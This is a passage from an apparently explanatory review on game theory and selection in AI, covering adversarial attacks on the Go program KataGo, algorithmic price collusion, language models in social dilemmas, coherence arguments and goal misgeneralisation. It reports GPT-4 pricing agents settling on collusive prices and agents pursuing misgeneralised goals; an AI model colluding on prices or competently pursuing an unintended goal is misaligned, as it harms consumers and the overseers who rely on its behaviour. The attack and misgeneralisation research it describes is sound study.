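Self-play falls short of this because it tests a program only against opponents like itself. If KataGo misjudges rings of stones, the mistake lowers its reward only when an opponent builds such a position and exploits it, which a copy with the same blind spot is unlikely to do. The mistake can survive just as a bad response to a move that nobody makes can survive in the ultimatum game. KataGo resists invasion by the rivals that its own training produces, but an equilibrium strategy has to be unbeatable even by strategies that nobody has tried. Regret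 minimisation in poker avoids this problem by calculating what every available action would have earned, so a profitable reply to a mistake builds up regret and the program starts to play it.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so the results form a cycle as in Rock-Paper-Scissors. It had been argued that strong players of games like Go should instead form a ladder, in which whoever beats a strong player also beats the weaker ones. Wang and colleagues also point out that some idealised forms of self-play provably converge to equilibrium.

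KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions where the trick was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. But after further training, it used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games against an updated KataGo that searched 4,096 positions.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on more such positions. They also ran nine rounds of training in which the program and an adversary each learned to beat the other.

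| Program | New adversary's win rate | Positions the program searched per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023 | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 512 |
| After nine rounds, against the last-round adversary | 42% | 65,536 |

The attack on the December 2023 version made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. Training it took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The attack that won 81% of its games took less than 5% as much computation to train as the defended program. A third defence replaced KataGo's network with one of a different design, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play.

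After the nine rounds, the program rarely lost to any adversary it had trained against, and attackers needed more computation to beat it when it searched further. But each defence protected it mainly against attacks it had already faced. Unlike amateurs, who learn to avoid every version of the ring trick, the programs did not generalise from one ring to slightly different ones.

### Pricing algorithms

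Two firms that sell similar products have partly shared interests. Each gains by undercutting the other, but both earn more if neither does. In "Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (2020), the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello let value-based learners set prices in a simulated market of this kind. Their main set-up had two identical firms, and each unit cost 1 to make. In every period, each algorithm saw the previous period's prices and chose one of 15 prices.

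If the firms met only once, the equilibrium price would be about 1.47 and each would earn about 0.22. If they set prices jointly to maximise their total profit, they would charge about 1.93 and earn about 0.34 each. Calvano and colleagues measured the *profit gain*, which is 0% at the one-shot equilibrium and 100% at the joint maximum. In their main experiment, the algorithms' profit gain averaged about 85%. The algorithms had no instruction to cooperate and could communicate only through prices. They typically needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle.

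High prices can be consistent with game theory because the firms meet repeatedly. A firm that undercuts a rival charging 1.93 earns the most at a price of about 1.66, which raises its profit from 0.34 to 0.41 for one period. If the rival responded by charging 1.47 from then on, the first firm would earn only 0.22 in every later period. Undercutting would then be unprofitable for any firm that values a unit of next period's profit at more than about 0.39 of a unit today. The algorithms valued it at 0.95, so high prices backed by the threat of such a response can be an equilibrium of the repeated game.

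To look for such a threat, Calvano and colleagues forced one algorithm to cut its price for one period after learning had finished. The other algorithm cut its price in response, and both then returned to roughly their earlier prices over several periods, which looks like a learned punishment followed by forgiveness.

Other economists argue that high prices may instead come from incomplete learning. A value-based learner updates its estimate only for the price it has just charged, so its estimates for other prices can become badly out of date. Suppose two firms with no memory choose between a high and a low price, with the payoffs of the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where charging the high price is cooperation. Both start with the low price and earn 1, but each still has an old estimate of 2 for the high price. As their estimates for the low price fall towards 1, both switch to the high price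 at about the same time and earn 3. They may then keep charging it for a long time if they rarely try the low price again. Threats cannot be sustaining the high price, because neither firm can respond to what the other did.

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza analysed this kind of accidental coordination in 2022, and gave a condition under which it disappears and the algorithms learn to avoid dominated actions. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much lower if the algorithms also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using what those prices would have earned. Regret minimisation uses the same information in poker. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise traced high prices to insufficient exploration.

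In a 2023 reply, "Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?", Calvano and colleagues accepted that algorithms can reach high prices even where collusion could not be an equilibrium. They argued that algorithms can also learn real collusive strategies, and that the outcome depends on how much and in what way the algorithms explore. The method used against KataGo could help distinguish the two cases. If a new rival trained against a frozen pricing algorithm can earn more by undercutting it, the high price was not an equilibrium.

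Language models can reach high prices without a long period of learning. In "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models" (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer asked pairs of GPT-4 agents to set prices in a similar market, with their past prices and profits in the prompt. The agents quickly settled above the one-shot equilibrium price. Small changes in the wording of the instructions greatly changed how far above it they went, and the agents' written plans suggested that they priced high partly to avoid price wars. Since no payoff from this market had changed the model's parameters, selection within the market can't explain the result. GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models may choose quite different prices.

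### Language models in social dilemmas

In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues trained language models by self-play, against copies of themselves, on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. They reported better results on tests of mathematics and reasoning, but these results do not show that the models' play came closer to equilibrium. Measuring the models' exploitability in Kuhn poker would be a more direct test, and the game is small enough to calculate it exactly.

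Most studies instead describe a game to a commercial model and ask for its move. These studies show how training on other material carries over to a new game, and the selection argument supports no firm prediction about this transfer.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every player chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Each player also received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. With all seven players in one group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 tokens to its contributor, so the equilibrium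 is to contribute nothing.

| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Share contributing 5 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The last five rows are reasoning models. People in an earlier experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 on average. o1-mini came closest to the equilibrium and earned about 39.8 tokens a round, compared with 40 if everyone contributes nothing and 52 if everyone contributes everything.

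Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning does not necessarily lead to cooperation. The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is weaker, because the models differ in many other ways, the figures for o1-preview and for o3-mini with high reasoning come from one run each, and o3-mini contributed more at its higher reasoning settings. Models whose contributions declined were more likely than the cooperative ones to mention the Nash equilibrium when justifying their choices, and may be applying game theory they learned from text. The prompt did not state the players' goal, so a model that contributed everything had not failed at a task.

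In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and told each to minimise its own total penalty. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers multiplied all four numbers by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000, which should make no difference to how the models play. They ran 10,000 games in all, using five languages and telling each player that it was either cooperative or selfish.

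Multiplying every payoff leaves each player's best replies unchanged. Since the players knew that there would be ten rounds, backward induction implies constant defection at every scale. The models cooperated often, and how often depended on the scale:

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate across scales | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
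| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Han and colleagues also compare this play with two models of selection. In the replicator equation, scaling up the payoffs changes only the speed of evolution. In a finite population of imitators, larger payoffs strengthen selection relative to chance, so constant defection becomes more common. Averaged over the five language models, however, the share of play resembling constant defection fell as payoffs grew, mainly because of GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok. Han and colleagues stress that the comparison is only descriptive, because nothing was selecting among the language models during the experiment.

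The scale of the penalties even changed the effect of the instructions. When every penalty was 1 or less, all five models cooperated more if told they were selfish than if told they were cooperative. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts described the outcomes as penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. That flaw can't explain the effect of scale within a language, since the wording was the same at every scale. The models evidently respond to the size of the numbers as well as to the incentives they represent.

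Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, changed the incentives in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units and, in each of ten rounds, can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If total contributions reach a target of 120, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, a catastrophe wipes out their savings with probability p.

A player who gives a fair share of 20 keeps the other 20 for certain if the target is met. If everyone gives nothing, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average, which is less than 20 when p is above one half. When p is below one half, the group does best to give nothing, and no equilibrium reaches the target. When p is above one half, giving 20 each is an equilibrium and the best outcome for the group, but giving nothing is also an equilibrium as long as p is below 1.

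Most of the five models gave about the same amount whatever the risk. Four gave substantial amounts even with no risk, where contributing is strictly dominated and helps nobody. Huynh and colleagues then removed moral language from the prompt and added that the player cared only about their own final cash payoff. The table shows the average total contribution per player in groups of six copies of the same model.

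| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target and did not state the player's goal, so some of the models may have taken reaching the target as their task. This would explain why Claude and Gemini stopped contributing at zero risk once the goal was clear. It does not explain why they still gave 20 at 10% risk, which earned them 20 when keeping everything would have earned 36 on average. A very cautious player might make that choice. But when Huynh and colleagues separately asked Claude,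 Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna, under the original wording, which plan had the higher average payoff, the models mostly answered correctly and still contributed much the same at every risk.

Huynh and colleagues also placed one copy of a model with five partners scripted to follow fixed rules, again with the original prompt. The models played the best possible reply in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the best reply was the fair share that they tended to give anyway. Qwen3 and Grok went on giving more than 8 units per game on average after reaching the target had become either certain or impossible. Early contributions might be a reasonable way to find out how partners behave, but no belief about the partners could justify these later ones.

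Qwen3's results also show that a group can contribute cooperatively on average and still miss its target. In groups of its own copies, players usually gave 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so the pool stopped at about 108 and almost every group missed the target. Huynh and colleagues found that Qwen3 skipped the last payment about as often when it was needed to reach the target as when it was not.

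Huynh and colleagues chose models that a company might run in large numbers rather than each developer's strongest, and they ran Qwen3 and Grok without extended reasoning. More capable models may respond better to the stakes. But in these experiments, most of the models kept to the fair share even when the risk was low, so keeping to it looks like a habit that happens to match an equilibrium when the risk is high.

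## Whether training produces rational agents

Training rewards good play in the situations it includes, but KataGo's losses show that this may not carry over to new ones. Some researchers make the stronger claim that enough optimisation, whether through training or through developers choosing among systems, produces agents that have consistent goals and plan how to achieve them. Such an agent would act rationally in new situations too, and anyone who knew its goals could predict much of what it would do.

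### The argument from exploitation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008). He argued that an AI system that does not maximise expected utility will waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, develops the idea in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. He argues that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes do badly by its own standards. Writers on AI call these *coherence arguments*.

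The simplest example is a *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay $1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A, pays $1 for B, pays $1 for C, and then pays $1 to get A back. It has lost $3 and gained nothing, and a trader can repeat the offers until the agent runs out of money. An agent that ranked C first, B second and A third would pay $2 and stop at C.

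Cyclic preferences violate transitivity, one of four axioms in a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, it acts as if it maximised expected utility. The other three are:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when C is unlikely enough, but not when C is likely enough.
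- **Independence:** if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is the same.

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) divides the argument into three premises. The *exploitability* premise is that violating any of the axioms exposes an agent to a series of trades with a guaranteed loss. The *avoidance* premise is that highly capable AI will not be exploitable in this way. The *informativeness* premise is that knowing that an AI acts as if it maximised expected utility helps predict what it will do.

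### When training removes a money pump

Training penalises cyclic preferences only if the cycles occur in training and lower the reward. Suppose an agent meets all three offers in one training episode in a thousand, and each payment is subtracted from its reward. Cyclic preferences then lower its average reward by 0.003. Under the replicator equation, they would take about 1,500 units of time to become a hundred times rarer relative to a consistent ranking that otherwise earns the same. If they also raised the average reward by 0.01 in other ways, they would spread instead. If every episode contained the full cycle and they had no such benefit, they would become a hundred times rarer in about 1.5 units.

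If training only offers B in exchange for A, an agent with cyclic preferences behaves exactly like one that ranks C above B and B above A, so selection cannot favour either. Selection also cannot favour either if what the agent gives up in its trades is something that the reward ignores, such as computing time.

Even if training penalises the loss, it may not make the agent's preferences consistent. The agent could learn never to take back something it has given up. Starting with A, it would then accept B, accept C and refuse A, losing no more than an agent with a fixed ranking. But it would still pay for A if it started with C, so its preferences would remain inconsistent.

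Defenders of the argument can reply that reinforcement learning often scores final outcomes, so strategies that go in circles get less reward than strategies that don't. This is a good reason to expect little wasteful circling in tasks like those in training, but a weaker reason to expect the same in unfamiliar tasks.

The argument still needs a result about selection itself. *Selection Theorems* (2021), by John Wentworth, proposes looking for theorems about which kinds of agent natural selection, machine learning or markets will favour across a broad class of environments. Such a theorem might show whether an agent's goals take the form of a utility function, and whether that function applies to states of the world or to whole sequences of events. Wentworth notes that coherence theorems show that some other strategy dominates an incoherent one. This gives a reason to expect selection to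 favour the other strategy, all else being equal, but the theorems do not directly concern selection.

Dominated strategies can survive selection if the strategy that dominates them is absent or if growth does not follow payoffs. Robson's criterion for shared risk is closer to what Wentworth wants because it identifies the type that selection favours, though that type does not always maximise expected utility.

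### Which premises the critics deny

| Premise | Rohin Shah | Elliott Thornley | Bales |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Exploitability** | Not disputed | Denied, mainly because of completeness | Denied because of continuity |
| **Avoidance** | Not disputed | Not disputed | Denied |
| **Informativeness** | Denied | Not disputed | Denied |

Shah, an AI researcher, argued in 2018 that an agent can maximise expected utility without having goals in the ordinary sense. For example, a robot that twitches at random maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does at each moment and 0 to everything else. A function like this can be constructed for any behaviour.

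Bales considers an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, then the banana for a carrot, then the carrot for an apple. Perhaps the agent wanted a different item at each moment and got what it wanted each time. The foraging animals' cyclic choices could be redescribed in a similar way, but in their case the food supply gave an independent reason to do so.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to restore the connection is to assume that the agent cares only about outcomes, such as which fruit and how much money it ends up with, so that paying to trade in a circle is a real loss. But the axioms give no reason to think that an AI will care about outcomes in this way. Training that rewards results may provide a reason, but this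 depends on how developers build AI and does not follow from the theorem.

Thornley, a philosopher, argued in "There Are No Coherence Theorems" (2023) that none of the theorems usually cited shows that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, does not concern dominated strategies. Money-pump arguments do, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

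Thornley concentrates on completeness. Someone may be unable to rank a career in law against one in music, even if the salary in law rises slightly. She is not indifferent between them, because if she were, the higher salary would make her prefer law. She might trade law for music, and later trade music for law at a lower salary than she first had. Thornley replies that she can avoid this by never choosing an option worse than one she has already turned down. If she can foresee the offers, this rule never requires her to act against her preferences.

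One objection is that someone who follows this rule will end up acting as if her preferences were complete. Once she has given up the better-paid law job, she will always refuse the worse-paid one, as if she preferred music to it. But if she had started in music, she might have accepted the worse-paid law job. No fixed ranking of the three jobs predicts both choices, so Thornley's reply seems to answer the objection.

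Bales suspects the money pump for completeness works when the aim is only to model an agent's behaviour. He rejects the exploitability premise because nobody has found a money pump for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and also to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This may be unwise, but the penny buys a lower risk, so it is not a guaranteed loss.

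Bales challenges the avoidance premise with the example of company boards. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member can have a consistent ranking, yet the majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Boards of companies in competitive markets still decide by majority vote, presumably because these cycles rarely cause serious losses or because voting has other advantages.

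An AI gains from consistent preferences only if someone can exploit inconsistent ones. A swindler can still cheat a perfectly consistent agent by lying to it. Making an AI's preferences fully consistent also takes effort and computing power that could be used to improve its other abilities.

Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation may still push AI towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations it is likely to meet. Grace (2021) takes a similar position in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* and includes selection for success among the sources of that push. This weaker claim fits the replicator calculation, in which the pressure depends on how often inconsistency loses reward and how much it loses.

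### Why the same reward can produce different goals

Even if training did produce agents with consistent goals, it would not determine which goals they had, because different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training. If two policies always earn the same reward, selection does not favour either.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with simple video games. In one, CoinRun, the agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin, which in training is always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin, the agent often ignored it and went past the obstacles to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the end" had always earned the same reward in training, and the agent had learned something closer to the second.

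In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal. In *capability misgeneralisation*, the agent becomes incompetent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that improving an agent's ability to predict the results of its actions can reduce capability misgeneralisation but make goal misgeneralisation worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

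The CoinRun agent may plan to reach the end of the level, or it may only have a habit of moving right. Testing it on a level where it had to go left first could help to distinguish the two. Planning should have an advantage when training contains many new situations that no fixed habit handles well, just as reasoning about opponents had an advantage when games kept changing.

More varied training can separate goals that would otherwise earn the same reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that this may make agents less likely to learn the wrong goal. But a few unusual levels may not be enough. Suppose an agent earns 1 for reaching a coin, which is at the end of the level in 99 levels out of 100. An agent that always runs to the end misses the coin in the remaining level and averages 0.99, while one that seeks the coin averages 1. If training stops when the average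 is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce either agent.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes training that reduces the largest expected regret across environments instead of raising the average reward. In the example, the agent that runs to the end has a regret of 1 in the unusual levels, however rare, while the coin-seeker has none. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average reward but not when it approximately minimises the largest regret. In tests on small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training but did not always find the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Developers still need to be able to generate levels where the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour.

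These experiments used agents trained from the start on a single kind of game. For language models, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* offers only the conjecture that goal misgeneralisation occurred in InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. InstructGPT competently answered questions that its developers did not intend it to answer, such as how to commit crimes, but the reward itself may have favoured such answers.

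### How consistent language models' preferences are

Researchers can test for consistent preferences directly by asking models to choose between outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, compiled 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the options swapped and combined the answers.

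They then fitted a model in which each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a language model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, for instance, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time. The better the fit, the more closely its choices follow a single ranking.

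Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had stronger preferences and fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%.

This is good evidence that the larger models' answers are consistent, but not that selection against exploitable agents made them so. Language models learn from text in which people regularly treat some outcomes as better than others, and a larger model may reproduce that ordering more accurately. Further training can also change the preferences. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, its political biases fell, including in new scenarios.

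The elicitation method also has weaknesses. The model could not answer that it had no preference, so the format cannot directly distinguish indifference from an inability to compare. Combining answers from the two orders in which the options were presented can also hide inconsistency. A model that always chose the first option would appear exactly indifferent between any two outcomes, but if it would also pay for whatever it chose, a trader who controlled the order could make it swap back and forth at a loss. This bias cannot explain the low rate of cycles, however, because it would make the combined answers look random.

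*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a follow-up, repeated the procedure on newer models. It fitted utilities to some of each model's choices and used them to predict the rest. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Religion | Animals | Countries | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.6% | 92.5% | 94.4% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.3% | 94.9% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
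| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.7% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 91.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.3% | 95.9% | 89.1% | 91.9% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% | 91.6% | 93.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.7% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 99.3% | 95.5% | 93.5% | 94.1% |

Consistency averaged 94.4%, and the models also passed checks for transitivity. Consistency does not clearly rise with model size in this group. The small Qwen3.5-9B averaged 93.6%, slightly more than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2.

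A model can rank options consistently but still assign them inconsistent values. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to judge how much a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If someone would pay 300 for one flight and 200 for another, for example, 100 should compensate them exactly for taking the second instead of the first. The models' answers were so inconsistent in this way that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about their own.

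All of these tests also rely on models' answers, which may not match their behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) therefore studies choices between real tasks. An earlier study tried to contrast answers with behaviour by comparing models' answers to a general moral question with their answers to more detailed versions of it. The paper criticises this approach because neither kind of answer reveals what a model would do. It also cites a 2026 study that examined models' choices and found only moderate consistency.

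If a model pursues the outcomes it ranks highly, offering it those outcomes should make it work harder. *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' performance on tasks by offering them outcomes they preferred, and found no reliable effect. The models may not have believed the offers, or may already have been doing their best. But without such an effect, a consistent ranking of outcomes is weak evidence that a model has goals it plans to achieve.

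## Selection among competing AI agents

Training changes the behaviour of a single network. After developers release a model, selection can also act on whole agents, because users and firms keep and copy the agents that serve them well and drop the others. An agent built on a language model combines the model with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each task. People can copy both exactly and alter a prompt in seconds, so a population of agents easily meets Lewontin's conditions of heredity and variation.

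### A market for arithmetic

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of 20 agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The experimenters switched off Claude's extended reasoning, so any working had to appear in its reply.

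Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, errors cost nothing, but an agent paid 1 for each token (a word or part of a word) it wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it. The experimenters created the new agent by picking one of the five most profitable survivors at random and having Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation". The table gives averages over ten runs of each market and of a control without payments.

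| | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors cost money** | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| **Tokens cost money** | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| **No payments** | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The agents did not know about the payments or bankruptcies, got no feedback and remembered nothing from earlier rounds. Claude did not know the rules either when it rewrote the prompts. The populations adapted because the rules determined which prompts survived to be copied. Where errors cost money, three wrong answers in a row bankrupted a new agent, so prompts that happened to ask for careful working lasted longer. Where tokens cost money, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer saw its balance fall by 209 a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. Prompts in that market came to include lines such as "You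 are a silent calculator". In eight of that market's ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Across all the agents in the experiment, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82, because the model mostly gets such problems right by writing out the steps. A prompt that produced short correct answers would have done just as well as one that produced short wrong answers, but selection for brevity mostly led to prompts that produced wrong answers. Biologists call such characteristics *correlated traits*, since selection on one also changes the other.

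The adaptation was also incomplete. An agent breaks even at 100 tokens per answer, but the final average was 160, so agents were still losing an average of 60 a round.

An agent's payments did not depend on what the other agents did, so the result supports Alchian's point about firms but does not test whether selection leads to equilibrium.

### When mutation has a direction

Some of the change could have come from the rewriting rather than selection, because a language model that has to vary a prompt may tend to make it longer and more careful. To measure this, Pilgrim and colleagues ran the control, in which they removed two agents at random each round and chose the newcomers' parents at random.

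Accuracy in the control rose by 29 percentage points, about half the rise in the market that fined errors. With only ten runs, this was not statistically significant, but it is too large to ignore. Final accuracy was significantly higher with fines than in the control, so selection probably contributed. Token use was not significantly higher, so the experiment does not show that selection raised it. The collapse in the token market is stronger evidence of selection, because if rewriting tended to make prompts more careful, that would have worked against the collapse.

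The control may exaggerate the effect of rewriting in the market with fines. On average, 0.74 agents went bankrupt each round in that market, while the experimenters removed two each round in the control, so the market's prompts went through fewer rewrites.

An earlier experiment, by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes in 2024, had no such control. They had language models play a donor game, in which a player can give something up so that another gains. In each of ten generations, the best-earning half of the agents survived, and newcomers wrote their strategies after receiving advice from the survivors. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and fell with GPT-4o. Pilgrim and colleagues point out that these trends might reflect how each model turns advice into a strategy rather than which agents survived. Vallinder and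 Hughes's agents also knew the rules, so they could reason about the game.

### Users who copy successful assistants

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied selection among agents whose payoffs do depend on each other. They simulated 512 users, each with an assistant that played games for them. Each assistant used one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and had either a collective or a selfish attitude. Beforehand, each model wrote 512 strategies for each attitude in each game and translated them into code. When a user copied another, they adopted that user's model and attitude but drew a new strategy from the matching set.

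There were three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

- **Public goods:** the group doubles all contributions and shares them equally.
- **Collective risk:** everyone receives 2 if at least half of the group contributes, and anyone who does not contribute keeps 1.
- **Common pool:** players harvest a stock that regrows only if enough of them show restraint.

After playing in groups of 4 or 64, each user compared scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with one randomly chosen user. The chance of copying that user was 50% if their scores were equal and 52.5% if the other user's score was 0.1 higher. Selection was therefore weak in any one generation, but the simulations ran for 2,000 generations. A user's model and attitude each also had a 0.25% chance per generation of changing at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs.

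| Game and group size | Collective attitude | Welfare (0% worst, 100% best) | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods, 4** | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish |
| **Public goods, 64** | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish |
| **Collective risk, 4** | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish |
| **Collective risk, 64** | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish |
| **Common pool, 4** | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective |
| **Common pool, 64** | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish |

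Without selection, the collective share would average 50%, because random changes favour neither attitude. Selection therefore slightly favoured the collective attitude in the common-pool game with four players and worked against it in every other case.

With 64 players, the results of the first two games come close to equilibrium play. In the public goods game, backward induction predicts that nobody ever contributes, and welfare of 4% means that almost nobody did. In the collective risk game, welfare would be about 24% if nobody contributed, and it ended at 23%. Contributing nothing is an equilibrium because no player can reach the threshold alone. But it is also an equilibrium for exactly half the group to contribute, and everyone does at least as well then, so selection led to an inferior equilibrium, as in the stag hunt.

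Groups of four stayed far from these outcomes. Willis and colleagues suggest this is because small groups sometimes consist entirely of cooperators by chance, and such groups do very well. But their results hardly changed when each user played 16 games per generation instead of 4, which should average out the effect of chance groupings. Differences in average payoffs may matter more. In the public goods game, a player gets back half of her contribution in a group of four but only 1/32 of it in a group of 64. In a smaller group, her choice also has more influence on strategies that cooperate only when enough others do.

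Stronger selection generally reduced the collective share further, but did not always reduce welfare. Larger groups were still more likely to have poor outcomes. The simulations leave out brand loyalty and obstacles to switching assistants, either of which would slow imitation.

### Why cooperation does better in pairs

Studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma give a more favourable result. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, which then played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. Each agent inherited one of these three attitudes and, for each match, drew a strategy from the matching set. Populations of 12 agents evolved by the Moran process, without mutation, until all had the same attitude.

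The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over in 500 runs. By luck alone, it would take over in a third of runs when it started with 4 of the 12 agents and in two thirds when it started with 8. In the runs with errors, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | 4 of 12 aggressive | 4 of 12, with errors | 8 of 12 aggressive | 8 of 12, with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
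| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |

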